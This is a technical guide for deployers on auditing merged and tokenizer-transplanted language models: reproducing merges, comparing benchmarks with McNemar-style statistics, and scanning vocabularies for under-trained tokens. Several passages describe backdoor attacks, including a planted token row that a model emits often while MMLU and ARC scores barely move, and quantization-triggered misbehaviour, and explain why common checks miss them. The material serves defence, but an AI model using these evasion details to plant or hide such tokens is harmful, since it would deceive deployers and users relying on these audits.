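1. Fetch the base and donors from their original publishers, using the commits that the maker used, and check any hashes and signatures.
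2. Install the same version of the merging software and run the recipe. If the maker merged in several stages, rebuild every intermediate model too.
3. Pair up the matrices of the two models by name. In the token matrices, pair up the rows by the token's text.
4. For every matrix and every token row, record the share of weights that differ and the largest difference.

Comparing the hashes of whole files is a quick first test, but a mismatch doesn't prove that the weights differ, because software can split the same weights into a different number of files or write different metadata into the header. If the maker offers only a quantized model, the deployer has to quantize the rebuilt model with the same tool and settings before comparing the two.

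How close the match should be depends on how the maker composed the model:

| Composition | What should be identical | What may differ in an honest rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Layer stacking | Every copied weight | Nothing, if the number format is the same |
| Tokenizer transplant | The inner layers and the shared tokens' rows, which should equal the base's | Some donor-only rows |
| Task arithmetic | Weights that no donor changed | Other weights, usually by a rounding step or so |
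| DARE, a method that discards differences at random | Weights that no donor changed | With one donor, up to half of the changed weights if the random seed is unknown |

For layer stacking and transplants, the deployer can make most of this comparison directly with the source models, before rebuilding anything.

### Rounding and tolerance

Many published models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two to three significant digits. Just above 0.5, the available values are about 0.004 apart, starting with 0.50390625 and 0.5078125, so a merged weight of 0.505 is stored as 0.50390625. Different hardware may add the same numbers in a different order, and a result close to the midpoint between two values can then round up in one run and down in the next. A difference of one step is at most 1/128 of the weight, or about 0.8%. Differences can grow to several steps if the software rounds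 after each operation instead of only at the end.

There seems to be no published standard for an acceptable difference, but the deployer can set one by running the recipe several times under conditions the maker might have used, such as on an ordinary processor and on a graphics card. The largest difference between these rebuilds, measured in rounding steps, is a reasonable tolerance. For a weight that ends up near zero, the step size should be that of the largest input weight, because the rounding error comes from the larger numbers.

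The pattern of the differences matters as much as their size. Rounding differences should be scattered through the model, while a deliberate change may be confined to a few rows of a matrix. The deployer should check each row separately, because an average over the whole matrix can hide such a change. If the matrix has one row for each of 49,152 tokens, a single altered row is only 0.002% of it.

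A generous tolerance for differences from the rebuild is risky. *Mind the Gap* shows that even the small errors introduced by GGUF quantization are large enough for someone to build a model that seems harmless at full precision but misbehaves once quantized. A full-precision match with the rebuild therefore does not show that a quantized copy is safe. Deployers are safer quantizing the rebuild themselves and testing the result.

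### Random choices and changed defaults

Even when the recipe is accurate, a rebuilt model can differ from the published one by more than rounding error, because some merge methods make random choices. For each donor, DARE keeps each weight's difference from the base with probability *d*, sets the others to zero and divides those it keeps by *d*, so that the average stays the same. If two runs use different random seeds (the starting numbers for the random choices), one will keep a difference that the other sets to zero in a share 2*d*(1 − *d*) of cases, which is half when *d* is 0.5. The same seed can also give different choices on different hardware.

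A missing seed does not make the check useless. In the plain form of DARE with one donor, each weight can have only two possible values:

W_0 or W_0 + λ (W_1 − W_0) / d

A weight that matches neither of the two possible values, after allowing for rounding, did not come from the stated recipe. The deployer can also count the weights that have the second value, which should be about a share *d* of the weights the donor changed. Each extra donor can double the number of possible values, so the test soon becomes weak.

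Orthogonal matching pursuit makes no random choices, but it can magnify rounding errors. If two shared tokens fit almost equally well, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one the software picks, and the rebuilt row may then differ from the uploaded one by much more than a rounding step. A few such rows would not be surprising even in an untampered transplant. Repeating the calculation at higher precision or on other hardware may reproduce the uploaded row. If it doesn't, that token deserves particular attention when the deployer tests the model's output.

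Software versions matter because recipes often leave settings at their defaults. When an input model lacks a token, Arcee AI's current rules use the base model's row if it has one. If it doesn't, they use the row from the only model that has the token, or the average of all available rows if several models have it. A version with different rules would produce different token rows from the same recipe. An option to pad the vocabulary to a round size can also add empty rows. Differences with these causes tend to follow regular patterns, such as affecting every token that the base lacks, so trying a few earlier versions may resolve them.

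### What a match proves

If the rebuild still doesn't match, the maker may have used a different version of a donor, trained the model further without mentioning it, or tampered with the weights. The comparison can show where the weights differ, but not why someone changed them. The deployer can use the rebuild instead of the upload if it performs well enough, but it will lack any useful abilities that came from undisclosed training.

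A match between the rebuilt model and the released one proves that the maker followed the recipe, but the donor models could still be compromised. Hashes and signatures don't rule this out. In the attack by Liu and colleagues, the donor's hash and signature would both be valid if the attacker published it.

Merging the affected model with a clean one didn't remove the planted row either. Mergekit's default rules would copy the row into the clean model, and averaging two identical rows leaves the row unchanged.

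## Comparing benchmark results with the base and the donors

Checking the files and rebuilding the model show how its maker put it together, but not how well it works. To measure that, the deployer runs the same benchmarks on the composed model, its base and its donors, and compares the scores. These comparisons expose lost abilities well, but they can miss planted behaviour completely because many popular benchmarks never require the model to generate free-form text.

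### Choosing the tests

Each test should cover either an ability of the base that has to survive or a skill that the maker wanted from a donor.

| Kind of test | Example | Compare mainly with |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | MMLU; ARC, a set of school science questions | The base |
| A donor's skill | Japanese exam questions, if a donor was there for its Japanese | That donor, and the base |
| Arithmetic | GSM8K | The base |
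| Long written answers | Summaries, explanations, programs that have to run | The base and the donors |
| The deployer's own tasks | A few hundred real requests with known good answers | The base, and whatever model is in use now |

The composed model may fall somewhat short of a donor on that donor's own skill, but if it does no better than the base, adding the donor was pointless. The same run can include refusal tests, although interpreting their results takes more care.

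A benchmark can reveal lost ability only if the base model scores well above guessing. Ministral 3B, one of the five small models that Liu and colleagues used, scored 24% on MMLU before anyone altered it. Each MMLU question has four options, so guessing gives 25%, and no transplant could have made that score much worse. Guessing also makes large losses look smaller than they are. A model that falls from 58% to 30% has lost 28 of the 33 points it had above guessing, although its raw score has fallen by only about half.

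A single average over the whole suite can hide a serious loss. After retraining their largest transplanted model, Corrêa and colleagues taught it to follow instructions and compared it with Qwen3 4B, Alibaba's chat version of the same base. Their model had the better average over nine tests, 53.6 against 51.4, but was far behind on programming (47.6 against 86.6) and on following precise instructions (41.7 against 79.3). The other seven tests measured knowledge and reasoning, where it was ahead. If the three groups of tests had counted equally, Qwen3 4B would have led by about 69 to 48. Corrêa and colleagues attribute the gap to their training data, which contained little code. A deployer who needs a coding assistant would want to know about the gap whatever its cause, so it is safer to judge each group of tests separately.

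### Keeping the runs comparable

Within each benchmark, every run should use the same prompts, worked examples, number format for the weights, and version of the testing software, so that only the model changes. Goddard and Fernandes Neto, for instance, put five worked examples before each GSM8K question and none in their other tests. A published score obtained with a different prompt is no substitute for running the base again.

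Chat templates complicate the comparison. If the composed model and the base expect the same conversation format, the deployer can use one trusted template for both. If a donor expects a different format, using the base's template would understate its ability, so each model should get its own template and the deployer should note the difference. After a transplant, the new vocabulary may lack the base's special markers, and the tokenizer will then break them into ordinary text. Rerunning the knowledge tests as plain text, without a template, helps show whether a drop in scores comes from the weights or the formatting. The deployer should also check the start-of-text marker separately, because Google's Gemma models do badly without it and some donors' tokenizers don't add one.

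Length limits can also distort the comparison, because software counts them in tokens. Gren and Kurfalı (2026), in *Efficient Low-Resource Language Models Using Tokenizer Transfer*, moved vocabularies between small monolingual models. On text in the new language, the average token covered 2.44 bytes with the old vocabulary and 4.57 with the new one. A limit of 256 tokens would therefore cut answers off after about 625 bytes with the old vocabulary and 1,170 with the new one. The deployer should set the limit high enough that few answers reach it, and count those that do. A rise in that count can also indicate that the model is getting stuck in loops and generating text until it reaches the limit.

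Greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable token, is the simplest setting for accuracy tests and makes results nearly repeatable. Users will probably get answers drawn at random from the more probable tokens, so the written tests should also run with the settings planned for release. Fixing the random seed doesn't make two models comparable if their vocabularies differ, because the same random number will pick out different tokens. Running the base twice under the release settings shows how many answers to expect to change by chance alone.

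Finally, the deployer should save every answer to every question, and not just the totals.

### Reading a small drop

Suppose the base answers 58% of 1,000 questions correctly and the composed model 56%. If the two scores came from separate samples of questions, the standard error of the gap (its typical size if chance alone were at work) would be

√(0.58 × 0.42 / 1000 + 0.56 × 0.44 / 1000) ≈ 0.022

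The gap of 0.02 is about 0.9 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much in over a third of such comparisons, so the drop seems to be weak evidence of a real difference.

But both models answered the same questions, and this calculation makes no use of that. Questions that both got right, or both got wrong, tell us nothing about which model is better. What matters is how many answers the composed model lost (right before, wrong now) and how many it gained. If the models were equally good, each changed answer would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. The difference between losses and gains would then have a standard error of √(lost + gained), which gives

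z = (lost − gained) / √(lost + gained)

Statisticians call this McNemar's test. The same two-point drop can give very different results:

| | Lost | Gained | Answers changed | z | 95% range for the true change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few changes | 30 | 10 | 40 | 3.2 | −3.2 to −0.8 points |
| Many changes | 120 | 100 | 220 | 1.35 | −4.9 to +0.9 points |

With 30 losses and 10 gains, the drop is almost certainly real, since 40 coin tosses split at least that unevenly about once in 450 tries. The same net drop of 20 could easily be chance if it came from 120 losses and 100 gains.

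That doesn't make the second model safer, because it gave a different result on 220 of the 1,000 questions, which is a lot for a model that was supposed to be the base plus one new skill. The deployer should first check how many answers change when the base runs twice. If far fewer change, the deployer should then read some of the changed answers and sort the losses by topic. If the 120 losses are spread over every subject, they suggest general disturbance, while a concentration in questions with large numbers would point to the tokenizer.

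The range in the last column comes from the standard error of the change,

√(lost + gained − (lost − gained)² / n) / n

where *n* is the number of questions, and extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. For answers graded on a scale, the deployer can subtract one model's grade from the other's on each question, and divide the average difference by its own standard error. If several questions refer to one passage, they tend to go wrong together, so the passage should count as one unit.

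Published results usually give only total scores, so readers can't compare two models question by question and have to use a less precise calculation. Goddard and Fernandes Neto list typical standard errors of 0.4 points for MMLU, 1.3 for GSM8K and 1.4 for ARC. Liu and colleagues used only 128 ARC questions, so each of their ARC scores has a standard error of about four points, and two scores have to differ by about 11 points before the gap is clear. A deployer who keeps each model's individual answers can detect much smaller differences with the same number of questions.

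### Margins and many tests

Liu and colleagues advise blocking a release after any statistically significant loss. This works badly as a rule for approving models because it can block a release over a trivial loss if the benchmark has enough questions, and can allow one despite a large loss if there are too few.

A better approach is to decide beforehand how much loss is acceptable on each test, and to approve the model only if the whole 95% range stays within that margin. With a margin of four points, the model with 30 losses and 10 gains passes, because its true loss is probably no worse than 3.2 points. The model with 120 losses and 100 gains fails, because its loss could be as large as 4.9. So the model with the significant loss passes, and the one without it doesn't. Failing here doesn't prove that the second model is bad, only that 1,000 questions were too few to clear it. The number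 needed for a range of plus or minus *w* is roughly

n ≈ 1.96² × (share of answers that change) / w²

To get within one point, the deployer would need about 1,500 questions if 4% of answers change, but about 8,500 if 22% do.

A deployer needs to set the margins before comparing results, since someone who has already built the product can find almost any loss tolerable. Liu and colleagues similarly counted a transplant as usable only if its perplexity was at most 1.25 times the original's and its accuracy fell by no more than two points, and they applied these limits without looking at how well the planted tokens worked. A deployer may want tighter limits for a few essential tasks and looser ones for abilities the product hardly uses.

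A large suite also makes false alarms more likely. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a single result counts as evidence of damage only if the probability of getting it by chance is below 1 in 400. The split of 30 losses and 10 gains would just qualify.

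Approval needs no correction for the number of tests if the model has to stay within the margin on every one. A model that is really over the margin on some test has at most a 2.5% chance of passing that test, so its chance of passing them all is no higher, however many there are. The drawback is that good models fail too often. One with a 90% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests has only a 12% chance of passing them all. It makes sense to base the decision on a handful of large tests and to treat bad results on the others as reasons to investigate. Repeating a suspicious test with fresh questions usually takes less effort than arguing about the correction.

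### Measuring loss when the tokenizers differ

Perplexity is a sensitive sign of damage because every piece of a text contributes to it, but the usual version gives wrong answers after a transplant. A model's total loss on a text is the sum of −ln *p* over its tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The unit is the nat. Perplexity per token is then

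exp(total loss / number of tokens)

A different tokenizer changes the number of tokens even when the text and the total loss stay the same. Dividing by the length of the text in bytes avoids this:

bits per byte = total loss / (number of bytes × ln 2)

Here are three models reading the same 1,000 bytes:

| | Tokens | Total loss (nats) | Perplexity per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
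| Base | 250 | 600 | 11.0 | 0.87 |
| Composed, longer tokens | 200 | 600 | 20.1 | 0.87 |
| Composed, shorter tokens | 300 | 720 | 11.0 | 1.04 |

The second model predicts the text exactly as well as the base, although its perplexity per token is nearly twice as high. The third is 20% worse than the base, but perplexity per token does not show this difference.

Gren and Kurfalı also divide the loss by bytes, but they measure it only on the second half of each text, after giving the model the first half as context for identifying the language. A deployer who does this should cut the text at the same byte for every model, since cutting after the same number of tokens would give the models different passages. Perplexity per word, which Liu and colleagues report, can also be compared across models, because the number of words doesn't depend on the tokenizer. It can't be compared with perplexity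 per token, though, and is always higher when words contain several tokens.

### What honest transplants cost

A deployer needs some idea of how much damage to expect when nobody has planted anything. Goddard and Fernandes Neto measured three transplants, all without further training. The table shows scores before and after, with 64 shared tokens per new row:

| Base, and source of the new vocabulary | Numbers split alike? | MMLU | LAMBADA | GSM8K | Bits per byte |
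|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral NeMo 12B, Llama 3 | No | 64.5 → 62.2 | 78.2 → 69.0 | 55.9 → 14.6 | 0.53 → 0.74 |
| Llama 3 1B, Qwen 2.5 | No | 36.7 → 36.4 | 62.0 → 62.0 | 6.8 → 1.4 | 0.66 → 0.72 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo | Yes | 72.0 → 70.6 | 71.7 → 64.0 | 82.6 → 78.0 | 0.58 → 0.68 |

All three transplants look nearly harmless on MMLU, but other benchmarks show larger losses. Arithmetic accuracy collapsed in the two pairs whose old and new tokenizers split numbers differently. It held up much better in the third pair, which the researchers added to test whether the mismatch in number splitting explained the collapse. Accuracy on AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, still fell from 56.4% to 44.2% in that pair.

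The small Llama model also shows that a transplant can lose arithmetic for reasons other than bad token rows. Qwen's tokenizer splits every number into single digits, and Llama already had rows for those, so the transplant had no number rows to compute. But the model then had to process numbers in a form it had rarely seen in training. Filling all the new rows with zeros gave the same GSM8K score, 1.4%, so a better method of computing rows could not have helped.

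MMLU and ARC scores were also the same whether the new rows were set to zero or properly computed. The two vocabularies shared 86% of their tokens, including nearly all the English ones in the tests, so the tests rarely used the roughly 41,000 new rows. A deployer should therefore run the new tokenizer over the test suite and count how many of the donor-only tokens occur in it. If most never do, the results are little evidence of how well the model handles them, and the deployer needs to test on more text in the languages or formats the new vocabulary was meant to cover.

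Corrêa and colleagues swapped in a vocabulary less than a third as large, and their losses were heavier. They tested three sizes of Qwen3 in Portuguese, before any retraining:

| Test | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALAME (last word of a passage) | 46.0 → 20.5 | 53.6 → 26.4 | 57.9 → 23.8 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 41.8 → 25.2 | 50.8 → 26.1 | 60.4 → 33.1 |
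| BLUEX (university entrance exams) | 43.0 → 39.8 | 57.2 → 42.0 | 70.0 → 51.9 |
| ENEM (national entrance exam) | 49.5 → 42.1 | 65.2 → 58.8 | 77.6 → 36.0 |
| MMLU | 43.5 → 40.0 | 55.5 → 50.8 | 68.6 → 58.9 |

Scores generally fell more on tests that ask for a missing word than on multiple-choice tests. The researchers expected this, because replacing the vocabulary directly disturbs the model's choice of the next token. The largest model's ENEM result doesn't fit the pattern. After the transplant, it scored below the smallest model on ENEM but well above it on MMLU, and nobody has explained why. Without ENEM in the suite, the transplant would have looked much less harmful.

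The donor matters as much as the method. Liu and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the vocabularies of four other small models, with nothing planted:

| Vocabulary from | MMLU | LAMBADA | Perplexity per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B itself (unaltered) | 58% | 64% | 14.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 56% | 62% | 17.3 |
| Ministral 3B | 52% | 48% | 58.8 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 31% | 22% | 28.4 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 30% | 21% | 29.0 |

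With either Qwen vocabulary, Gemma scored little better than chance on MMLU. This may be partly because Qwen's tokenizers add no start-of-text marker, but Liu and colleagues did not investigate that possibility. The Ministral vocabulary raised perplexity to about twice the level that the Qwen vocabularies did, yet lowered the MMLU score by only six points, so neither measure can substitute for the other. Giving Qwen2 0.5B the vocabulary of its close relative Qwen3 0.6B changed none of the scores.

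Gren and Kurfalı found that loss can improve while grammatical accuracy gets worse. They transplanted vocabularies across 30 pairs of languages, using models about the size of GPT-2, so their figures may not carry over to modern models. Without training, orthogonal matching pursuit cut the median loss per byte in the new language from 4.33 to 2.67, but median accuracy at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones fell from 71% to 65%. The sum of the losses in the old and new languages rose from 5.55 to 7.05, so the loss in the old language must have risen sharply. Anyone who adds a language to a model should test both the old language and the new one.

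Their study also compares orthogonal matching pursuit with the older method of averaging the base's rows for a token's pieces. Averaging gave a somewhat higher loss (2.93) but slightly better grammar accuracy (66%). After a short training run in the new language, the two methods had nearly equal losses, 1.68 and 1.69, and both exceeded 85% grammar accuracy. On this evidence, a deployer who can train the model a little loses almost no performance by choosing averaging, which never uses a donor's rows.

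### What benchmarks miss

A planted token can have little or no effect on these scores. For each of their 20 pairs of small models, Liu and colleagues ran the same tests on an honest transplant and on one with a planted token. In the table, each cell shows the honest result first and the planted one second:

| Base, and source of the vocabulary | Highest emission rate | MMLU | ARC | LAMBADA | Perplexity per word |
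|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 0.5B, Ministral 3B | 1.00 | 34% → 34% | 28% → 27% | 41% → 2% | 43 → 735 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, Ministral 3B | 1.00 | 42% → 42% | 33% → 31% | 34% → 10% | 107 → 447 |
| Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B | 1.00 | 39% → 39% | 42% → 41% | 42% → 31% | 35 → 50 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.88 | 31% → 31% | 32% → 32% | 22% → 21% | 28.4 → 28.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2 0.5B | 0.77 | 30% → 30% | 33% → 33% | 21% → 20% | 29.0 → 29.4 |
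| Gemma 3 1B, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.70 | 25% → 25% | 25% → 25% | 17% → 16% | 46.1 → 46.5 |

In the first row, the model could hardly complete a passage any more, but its MMLU score stayed the same. In the last three rows, scores on all four tests changed by at most a point or two. Across all 20 pairs, the planted token changed the MMLU score by at most one point and the ARC score by at most two.

A planted token can leave a model's MMLU score unchanged because the testing software usually compares the probabilities of just four tokens, A, B, C and D, and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer. The planted token increases the sum that every probability is divided by, which shrinks all four by the same factor and keeps their order. If the model gives the four letters 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and a planted token then takes 99% of the total, the letters drop to 0.4%, 0.3%, 0.2% and 0.1%.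 A is still the answer, although in ordinary use the model would almost always output the planted token. The token's input row can't affect the result either, because the question never contains the token.

For ARC, however, the software scores each answer's full text, so the sum over the vocabulary can differ between answers from the second token onwards. A planted token may therefore occasionally change which answer scores highest, though the effect was evidently small.

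LAMBADA can reveal a planted token because the correct word has to rank above the rest of the vocabulary, but this works only if the planted token often ranks first. A token can appear in most answers without ever ranking first. If a token has a 1% chance at every step, the chance that it appears in a 256-token answer is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or 92%, yet perplexity per token rises by only 1% and the most probable token never changes. This is only a rough model of the experiment, because software that discards unlikely tokens before sampling would lower the 92%. Still, it fits the fourth row quite well, where perplexity rose by 1.4% and the token appeared in 88% of answers to GSM8K questions.

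The honest transplants in the last three rows were already too damaged to use. Only one pair in the table, Gemma 3 1B with Gemma 2's vocabulary, met the researchers' own standard for a usable transplant, and its LAMBADA score fell by 11 points. The table therefore has no example of a usable model with a frequent planted token and no drop in benchmark scores. But the argument about MMLU doesn't depend on whether the model is usable, and it applies to any test that scores a fixed set of single-token answers.

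Benchmarking the donor doesn't help detect a planted row. When the researchers added one to Ministral, its perplexity per word went from 93.86 to 93.90 and its accuracy stayed within a point. If the donor is a copy of a well-known model, repeating the transplant with the original publisher's files gives a clean version to compare against, but comparing benchmark scores with that version wouldn't reveal a planted row either.

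Tests with written answers can also miss a planted token if the grader checks only part of the answer. Goddard and Fernandes Neto scored GSM8K with a flexible rule for finding the number in the model's answer, which is sensible when measuring arithmetic. Such a rule would accept a solution with the right number even if it had an insult in the middle.

Fixed-option tests are more useful if the software also records the total probability of the permitted answers while scoring each question, which requires no extra model runs. If the base usually gives A, B, C and D a combined 95% and the composed model gives them 2%, most of the probability has moved to tokens outside the list, even though accuracy hasn't changed. This check would catch a dominant token, but a token with a 1% chance at each step would barely change the total. Finding that token requires counting tokens in the model's free-form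 answers.

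## Inspecting the vocabulary and the token weights

A benchmark tests only the tokens that occur in its questions and answers, so it can miss a fault that affects a single entry in a vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Checks of the vocabulary and the token matrices cover every entry, mostly without generating text. They are good at exposing accidental faults but often miss rows that someone planted deliberately.

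### Listing the changed tokens

The deployer first lists every row of the composed model's token matrices, with its number, its text, and the matching entries in the base and the donor. Most rows will usually be shared tokens that nobody has touched. The others fall into four groups:

| Entry | How to recognise it | What to compare its row with |
|---|---|---|
| Donor-only token | The donor has the text, the base does not | The same token's row in the clean rebuild |
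| Renamed token | Its weights match a row that has different text in the base or donor | The trusted tokenizer's entry for that row |
| Reused reserved entry | The publisher's original marks it as spare, but here it has text of its own | The rows of the entries that are still spare |
| Row without text | Its number is higher than any in the vocabulary | The other rows without text |

Counting the vocabulary entries does not reveal whether someone has reused a reserved entry, because reuse leaves the total unchanged. Such reuse can be innocent, as when someone assigns a spare entry to a new chat marker. Land and Bartolo (2024) note in *Fishing for Magikarp* that publishers deliberately include spare entries so that others can fine-tune a model without changing its tokenizer.

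The list has to cover every file that can define a token. Liu and colleagues, for example, recorded their planted token in a separate file for added tokens. The script should also compare the underlying bytes rather than the displayed text, since some vocabularies contain invisible characters or full-width digits that look much like normal digits.

A person can skim about 100,000 tokens in half a day, at ten per second, according to a developer's estimate cited in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026). At that pace, the 57,000 donor-only tokens in the Mistral NeMo example would take just over an hour and a half. Skimming can turn up insults, advertising and scraps of web pages. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, for instance, has a cluster of tokens from Chinese lottery spam. But skimming can miss a planted token, because an attacker can give it any text, including an ordinary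 word.

### Decoding and re-encoding every token

Next, the deployer converts each token ID into text, encodes that text again and checks that the result is the same ID. If the result differs, Land and Bartolo call the token unreachable, meaning that the tokenizer never produces it from text.

Two groups of tokens need separate treatment. The first group is tokens that hold only part of a character and so can't be decoded on their own. They exist because UTF-8, the usual way of storing text as bytes, can use up to four bytes for one character. The second group is chat markers, which may also fail the test because many systems deliberately remove them from user text.

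The remaining failures usually come from configuration errors. Land and Bartolo found these particularly common when someone had manually added a custom vocabulary to an existing tokenizer. In Cohere's Command R models, more than 1,400 manually added emoji tokens were unreachable, and their weights showed that the models had never learned them. Google's Gemma had a similar problem with tokens for HTML tags, which its developers fixed after Land and Bartolo reported it.

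Some unreachable tokens are harmless. Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral, for example, all have single-byte tokens for ordinary letters that already have their own token. The deployer should therefore also run the test on the donor's original tokenizer and look for tokens that pass there but fail in the composed model. The composed model's tokenizer will split the text of these tokens into smaller pieces, so the transplant loses some of the efficiency that was probably its purpose.

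The test also shows whether a repair has worked. In the Indian-language project, it would have shown that the faulty space-and-line-break token was still reachable after the first fix.

Another useful check is whether every byte in normal text has a token. The tokenizer of StarCoder2, a programming model, has no token for one rare byte and replaces it with the end-of-text marker, so a single character containing that byte could make the model treat the text as finished.

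An unreachable token can still cause harm, because the reachability test applies only to the model's input. The model can output any token that has a row in the output matrix, so later tests of its answers must still cover unreachable tokens.

### Finding under-trained tokens

A tokenizer usually learns its vocabulary from different text than the model is trained on, so some tokens hardly ever occur in the model's training. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, which is a single token in one model's vocabulary. When asked about it, the model described a game about building forts. When a space in the middle split the name into two well-learned tokens, the model described the icon library.

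Land and Bartolo's scanner, Magikarp, checks a model's weights for two signs that a token had little or no training. It is named after SolidGoldMagikarp, a notorious under-trained token.

The first sign of an undertrained token is a short row in the input matrix. If the input and output matrices are separate, training adjusts a token's input row only when the token occurs in the text. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. The row of a token that never occurs therefore shrinks towards zero with weight decay, and stays at its small starting value without it. The scanner ranks tokens by the length of their input rows and treats the shortest as the most suspicious.

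The second trace is in the output matrix, where every training step affects every row. With η as the learning rate, p(v) as the probability the model gave to token *v*, and y_v equal to 1 if *v* really came next and 0 otherwise, one plain step changes the row by

−η (p(v) − y_v) h

For a token that never comes next, y_v is always 0, so each step pushes its row away from the current *h*. All such tokens get pushed by the same series of vectors and end up pointing in roughly the same direction. To find them, the scanner averages the output rows of a set R of tokens that are known to be unused, such as spare entries or bytes that never occur in valid text:

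u_ref = (1 / |R|) Σ_{i in R} u_i

It then computes each token's cosine distance from that average, which is 0 for rows pointing in exactly the same direction and 2 for opposite ones:

distance(t) = 1 − (u_t · u_ref) / (|u_t| |u_ref|)

Land and Bartolo rank tokens by the length of their embedding vectors when a model has separate input and output matrices, and by cosine distance when it uses one matrix for both. Vector length is unreliable if the developers applied no weight decay, as with the first version of OLMo, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Cosine distance can replace it for such models.

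Neither ranking has a natural cutoff, so the scanner sets aside unreachable tokens and partial characters, then tests the most suspicious 2% by prompting. It uses three prompts that would make almost any model produce an ordinary token. The first gives about 20 examples of a device that repeats its input exactly. The second asks what the token means, after an example whose answer begins by quoting the phrase. The third repeats the token several times. If the token's probability stays below 1% in all three, the scanner counts it as confirmed.

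OLMo's training data is public, so Land and Bartolo could compare the rankings with how often each token had occurred in training, and the two agreed closely. They also ran the prompts on all 49,575 eligible tokens and confirmed 191 as bad. Testing only the top 2%, or 993 tokens, had confirmed 175 of these (92%).

The 2% cutoff suits some models better than others. Testing confirmed 2,450 of 2,966 candidates in Qwen1.5 32B and 3,161 of 5,117 in Gemma 2B. When most candidates fail, more failing tokens probably lie beyond the cutoff, and the deployer should keep going down the ranking until failures become rare.

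A tokenizer that works well in one model can have many bad tokens in another. Pythia 6.7B and OLMo use the same tokenizer, but the scan confirmed only 14 bad tokens in Pythia and more than 170 in OLMo. The deployer therefore has to scan the composed model itself. Scanning the donor is also useful, because if the donor never learned a token, the token's row has no meaning to transfer, and the row computed for the composed model will be meaningless too.

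### Other scans

Other methods rely less on the length of a row. *GlitchHunter*, described in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024), links each token to its nearest neighbours and looks for clusters of bad ones. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, look at how unsure the model is when it has to repeat a token, measured by the entropy of its next-token probabilities:

H = −Σ_v p(v) ln p(v)

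One program for finding bad tokens starts from a single token, estimates the entropy for its 32 nearest neighbours, tests the eight with the highest estimates, and moves to the one with the highest entropy. It counts a token as bad only if all three prompt templates fail to get the model to repeat it.

With 2,000 tokens to test in each of ten models, *GlitchMiner* found an average of 980 bad tokens per model, compared with 886 for the length ranking. Three models account for nearly four fifths of that difference, with the largest gap in Llama 2 7B (532 against 186). The length ranking did slightly better on Qwen2.5 7B and found more bad tokens among the first 1,000 tested in Llama 3.1 8B. It still makes sense to start with the length ranking because it is quick, and to add *GlitchMiner*'s slower search if there is time.

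*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced GlitchQuiz, which also checks whether the model can spell a token and count its characters. In the *GlitchPatch* experiments, Tang and colleagues ran these tests on the whole vocabulary of ten models, including the recent Qwen3.8 27B. Between 11.9% and 19.5% of the tokens failed at least one test, whereas Land and Bartolo's stricter test typically confirms 0.1% to 1%.

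Much of this difference comes from the definition. Language models are often bad at counting letters, and 15% to 29% of the failing tokens failed only that task. The wider definition also picks up real problems. Tang and colleagues sampled failing tokens from five of the models, and 70.7% of the sampled tokens also failed at least one of three practical tasks: answering a question about a name, copying text and completing an identifier in code. For an audit, the most useful result is the set of tokens that pass in the base but fail in the composed model, since this excludes failures caused by the base's general weakness at spelling.

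Miyashita's method needs no prompts. It splits the output matrix W into its main directions by singular value decomposition, W = U S Vᵀ, and gives each token a score:

score(t) = Σ_k S_k |U_tk|

Tokens that score more than two standard deviations below the average become candidate bad tokens. This threshold flagged 2.2% of the vocabulary in Gemma 2 2B, 3.9% in Qwen2.5 1.5B and 4.9% in GPT-OSS-120B. The GPT-OSS-120B candidates included a Chinese token that users had already reported as faulty. Miyashita has not measured how many candidates are actually bad or how many bad tokens the score misses.

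A low score means much the same as a short output row, so the score is closer to Land and Bartolo's approach than it looks. S_k U_tk equals u_t · v_k, where u_t is the output row and v_k is the *k*th column of V, so the score is the sum of the absolute values of the row's coordinates along perpendicular directions. This sum lies between |u_t| and √d |u_t|, where *d* is the number of weights in the row.

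### Rows that nobody trained

All these studies examined models whose token rows came from training. The nearest case to a transplant is Rakuten 7B, a Japanese model whose makers added about 16,000 tokens to Mistral and then continued training. In Land and Bartolo's plots, the added tokens form a separate cluster, so a single cutoff for the whole vocabulary would have treated old and new tokens unequally. It seems safer to rank the new rows separately from the old ones in a composed model too.

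Nobody seems to have tested whether the indicators work on rows that were computed by software and never trained, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do. A short input row normally means that the token was rare in training, but the length of a computed row depends on the coefficients and on how closely the rows in the mixture align. For example, the average of four rows of equal length has the same length if they all point the same way, but half that length if they are mutually perpendicular. A short computed row may therefore indicate a poor mixture. A normal length is little evidence that a row is sound, because the model was never trained on any of these tokens.

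The direction test may partly work on transplanted tokens. If the donor never learned a token, that token's output row should resemble the rows of the donor's other unlearned tokens. If the base shares some of those other tokens and never learned them either, the tool may build the new row mostly from them, and the new row will then point towards the base's unused tokens. Without such shared tokens, the new row could point almost anywhere.

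Repetition prompts avoid this problem because they test how the model handles a token, regardless of where its row came from. For a transplant, the deployer should run them on every donor-only token instead of the top 2%. The OLMo experiment shows that testing about 50,000 tokens is feasible.

Even so, nearly all these methods look for tokens that are too weak, while a magnet token is too strong:

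| Check | What it flags | What it would make of a magnet token |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the input row | Short rows | Nothing in particular, since the output row is the problem |
| Distance from unused tokens | Output rows pushed away from the usual *h* | Looks healthy, because its row points towards the usual *h* |
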